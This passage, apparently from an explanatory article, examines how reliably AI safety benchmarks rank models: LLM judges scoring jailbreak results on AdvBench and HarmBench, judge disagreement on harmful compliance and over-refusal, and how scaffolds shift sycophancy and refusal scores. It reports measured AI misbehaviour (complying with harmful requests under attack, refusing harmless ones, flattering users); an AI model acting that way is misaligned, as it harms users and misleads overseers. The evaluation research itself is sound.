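|---|---|---|---|
| All models fail on the same prompts | Independent for every response | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Models fail independently | Identical for all responses to a prompt | 0.00 | 0.39 |

The models with nothing in common would seem to share more weaknesses than the models that fail identically. Real judges fall somewhere between these extremes, and their error rates alone aren't enough to determine where.

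The benchmark's own results show that the evaluator's errors are concentrated in some kinds of response. It reported unsafe-response rates of 11.1% for plain prompts and 18.7% under attack. If it had flagged 37.9% of acceptable responses throughout, as it did in the human-labeled sample, it would have reported a rate of 37.9% even for perfectly safe models. It must therefore have been much more accurate on most of the benchmark's responses than on that sample, perhaps because plain refusals are easy to recognize. Maple and colleagues warn that its errors may vary with the attack, the hazard and the model. If the responses it misjudges cluster on particular prompts, the errors would raise ICC(1).

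The human labels also have weaknesses. The 859 labeled responses came from only 15 prompts. Nine people labeled the first 40 responses and agreed well on the final verdict, with a reliability of 0.88, but a single person labeled each of the rest. If the evaluator disagrees with a label because of that person's habits, the disagreement still counts as the evaluator's error.

This benchmark would also be poorly suited to computing ICC(1) because Maple and colleagues selected its prompts by how models responded to them. They kept a prompt only if at least two of 12 models had given an unsafe response to it, and then preferred the prompts that most models had answered safely. Selecting prompts this way lowers the coefficient, though probably less for results under attack, because the selection used plain prompts.

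The two-judge rule in the study of four chat models removes many false successes, but it also records a 0 whenever either judge misses a harmful answer. If the missed answers cluster on certain prompts, they would increase the number of HarmBench prompts that appear to have broken no model.

How much two judges agree depends on what they are judging. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used two language models from different developers to label the responses of 21 open-weight models on four benchmarks. The two judges' estimates of how often each model refused harmless requests had a correlation of 0.990, but their estimates of how often each model complied with harmful requests had a correlation of only 0.356. On one benchmark, the judge from the Llama family labeled 0.11% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to toxic prompts as harmful compliance, while the judge from the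 Qwen family labeled 1.12% that way. The judges disagreed mainly about responses with partial disclaimers, indirect help or an opening safety warning.

The low correlation may be partly due to a lack of variation. Many of the models almost never complied, and when true rates are nearly equal, small differences between judges are enough to change the models' ranking. Refusal rates for harmless requests varied much more, from 0.3% to 41% on one benchmark.

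The paper's human check doesn't show which judge was right. One of the researchers inspected 50 disputed cases and reportedly agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. But if the judges disagreed on all 50, a human label could match at most one of them in each case, so the two counts should total at most 50, not 88.

### What more prompts cannot repair

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, worked out how disagreement between judges affects a ranking of models. The roughly 350,000 judgments in the data rate answer quality, not safety, but the structure is the same. The public benchmarks covered 42 systems, made from 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Nine language models scored each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5.

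For a ranking of systems, the error variance is

var(system × item)/nᵢ + var(system × judge)/nⱼ + var(system × item × judge)/(nᵢnⱼ) + var(noise)/(nᵢnⱼnᵣ)

Here nᵢ is the number of items (questions or prompts), nⱼ the number of judges and nᵣ the number of runs. With one run, the last two terms have the same divisor, so only repeated runs can separate them. The same is true of interaction and run noise in a success grid.

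Each repeat must also be a new run. In Anand's first attempt, the service that relayed requests to the judges cached their responses, and 99.8% of the repeats came back as identical copies, which would have made the noise appear to be zero. If this happened in a success grid with repeated runs, all the disagreement between models would look like stable, model-specific failure.

Anand repeated only the judging. Most systems answered each question once, so a lucky or unlucky answer still counts as part of the system-by-item interaction. To isolate a model's own run-to-run noise, researchers have to generate new responses to the same questions.

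Adding items shrinks every term in the formula except var(system × judge)/nⱼ. With one judge and an unlimited number of items, the reliability of the ranking therefore stops at

var(system) / (var(system) + var(system × judge))

On questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversational ability, this ceiling was 0.60 with all nine judges in the analysis. It rose to 0.798 when Anand kept only the six current models and left out three judges chosen to test the limits of the method. A single judge from the better panel could therefore never reach the conventional target of 0.8, but five judges could reach it with 30 questions.

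This ceiling is roughly the correlation between two judges' ratings of the same models, with each judge's ratings averaged over many prompts. That would put the single-judge ceilings in the refusal audit at about 0.99 for over-refusal and 0.36 for harmful compliance. Even with millions of responses, an audit that relied on one of those judges would rank the models poorly on harmful compliance.

The reliability of prompt rankings is also limited when there is only one judge. Even with unlimited models, it can't exceed var(prompt)/(var(prompt) + var(prompt × judge)). Rankings of prompts by difficulty might be very similar across thirty models because the judge makes the same mistakes when scoring all of them.

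A judge that gives every model higher scores changes the absolute level of the scores but not the ranking, as Stanford AIMS Lab explains. This would matter to a developer who must keep the attack success rate below 5%, but not to one who wants to know which of two models is safer.

Better instructions can raise the ceiling. With the same MT-Bench questions, systems and judges, it rose from 0.62 to 0.80 when the judges used the benchmark's own instructions, a 1-to-10 scale, and reference answers for some categories. When judges instead picked the better of two answers, the ceiling was 0.99, although a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Picking the better answer doesn't produce the yes-or-no label that a success grid needs, but reference answers and clearer criteria could help safety judges too.

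Anand prefers the smallest detectable difference between two systems, about 1.96 × √(2 × error variance), to a reliability coefficient. Unlike the coefficient, it doesn't require an estimate of how much systems differ in general. Even with 42 systems, the uncertainty in that estimate was larger than the estimate itself, while the detectable difference was precise to about 7%.

For the four chat models, the same formula gives 4.6 percentage points on AdvBench and 5.3 on HarmBench, excluding any judge error. The 7-point gap between Vicuna and Llama 2 on AdvBench is therefore probably real for prompts of that kind, as is the 12.5-point gap between Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 on HarmBench. This conclusion is much better supported than the reliability of 0.72 for AdvBench, because it concerns two particular models rather than a population of models.

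### Scaffolds and benchmarks

A deployed model often runs inside a scaffold, software that breaks up its task, gives it tools or has it check its own work. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether safety scores survive this change. Six leading models answered the same prompts directly and through three scaffolds:

- a loop in which the model could reason and use simple tools
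- a critic, played by the same model, that reviewed the first answer
- a "map-reduce" system that split the task into parts, had the model answer each separately and then combined the answers

The four benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and appropriate refusal. After exclusions there were 60,112 scored responses.

Map-reduce lowered the pooled safety rate by 7.3 percentage points, while the tool loop and the critic each lowered it by only 0.8. But individual models sometimes changed in opposite directions. With map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6's rate of resisting sycophancy fell by 16.8 points, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8.

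Question format may explain much of this. Map-reduce usually removed the answer options from the partial questions, which made the multiple-choice test more like an open-ended one. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that changing the format alone shifted the safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. The two formats also needed different scoring methods, which might account for part of that shift.

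To measure how reliably the data rank the models, Gringras made models the object of measurement and treated scaffolds and benchmarks as random facets. The analysis covered five models, excluding Gemini 3 Pro because the method required a complete table and that model had no valid sycophancy results. Each model had 16 safety rates, one for every combination of scaffold and benchmark. The generalizability coefficient for a model's average rate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879.

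The estimate is low mainly because of the model-by-benchmark interaction, which made up about 58.8% of the random variance. A model that did well on one benchmark often did comparatively badly on another. The published coefficients imply that overall differences between models made up only about 6% of the random variance, and that this variance excludes the benchmarks' average difficulty, which is the same for every model.

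The same interaction explained only 1.9% of the variance in single responses, compared with 15.1% for average differences between benchmarks and 77.6% for variation within cells. Averaging over hundreds of prompts removes most of the variation within cells, and benchmark difficulty cancels out because every model was tested on the same benchmarks. The interaction remains because each average covers only four benchmarks.

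Adding scaffolds therefore wouldn't help much. Calculated from the published figures, the coefficient would stay below 0.3 with four benchmarks, however many scaffolds were used. Gringras projects 0.51 for 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds, and nearly all of that gain comes from the added benchmarks.

The benchmark facet is hard to interpret, however. The four tests differ in topic, format, scoring and the kind of safety they measure. They may not be a sample from any clear population, and a model could reasonably be good at avoiding bias and bad at resisting flattery. Only 125 of the 2,617 prompts were unsafe requests that a model should refuse, and none of the benchmarks measures resistance to attacks. The 58.8% therefore shouldn't be taken as an estimate for two jailbreak benchmarks, even though the hardest of the four chat models to break also differed between AdvBench (Llama 2) and HarmBench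 (Qwen3).

The estimates also change a lot with small changes in the analysis.

| Analysis | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, five models | 0.25 | 0.00 to 0.88 |
| Without the sycophancy benchmark | 0.58 | 0.00 to 0.87 |
| Data before exclusions | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.75 |
| Six models, with a method that allows the gap | 0.37 | 0.00 to 0.89 |

Gringras concludes that a single composite score isn't a sound basis for deciding whether to deploy a model. This follows from the width of the intervals, but the intervals are equally compatible with a composite that ranks models well, so the study doesn't show that the true reliability is low.

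The large number of responses can't fix this, because the coefficient depends on the variance between models and there are only five of them. If models' true averages follow a normal distribution, the variance in a sample of five will fall between 0.12 and 2.8 times the true variance in 95% of samples. With 30 models, it would usually fall between 0.55 and 1.6 times the true variance. The coefficient's intervals come from 10,000 rounds of a bootstrap, which draws models from the panel at random with replacement and recalculates the coefficient. But five models can form only 126 different panels, most of which contain some model more than once.
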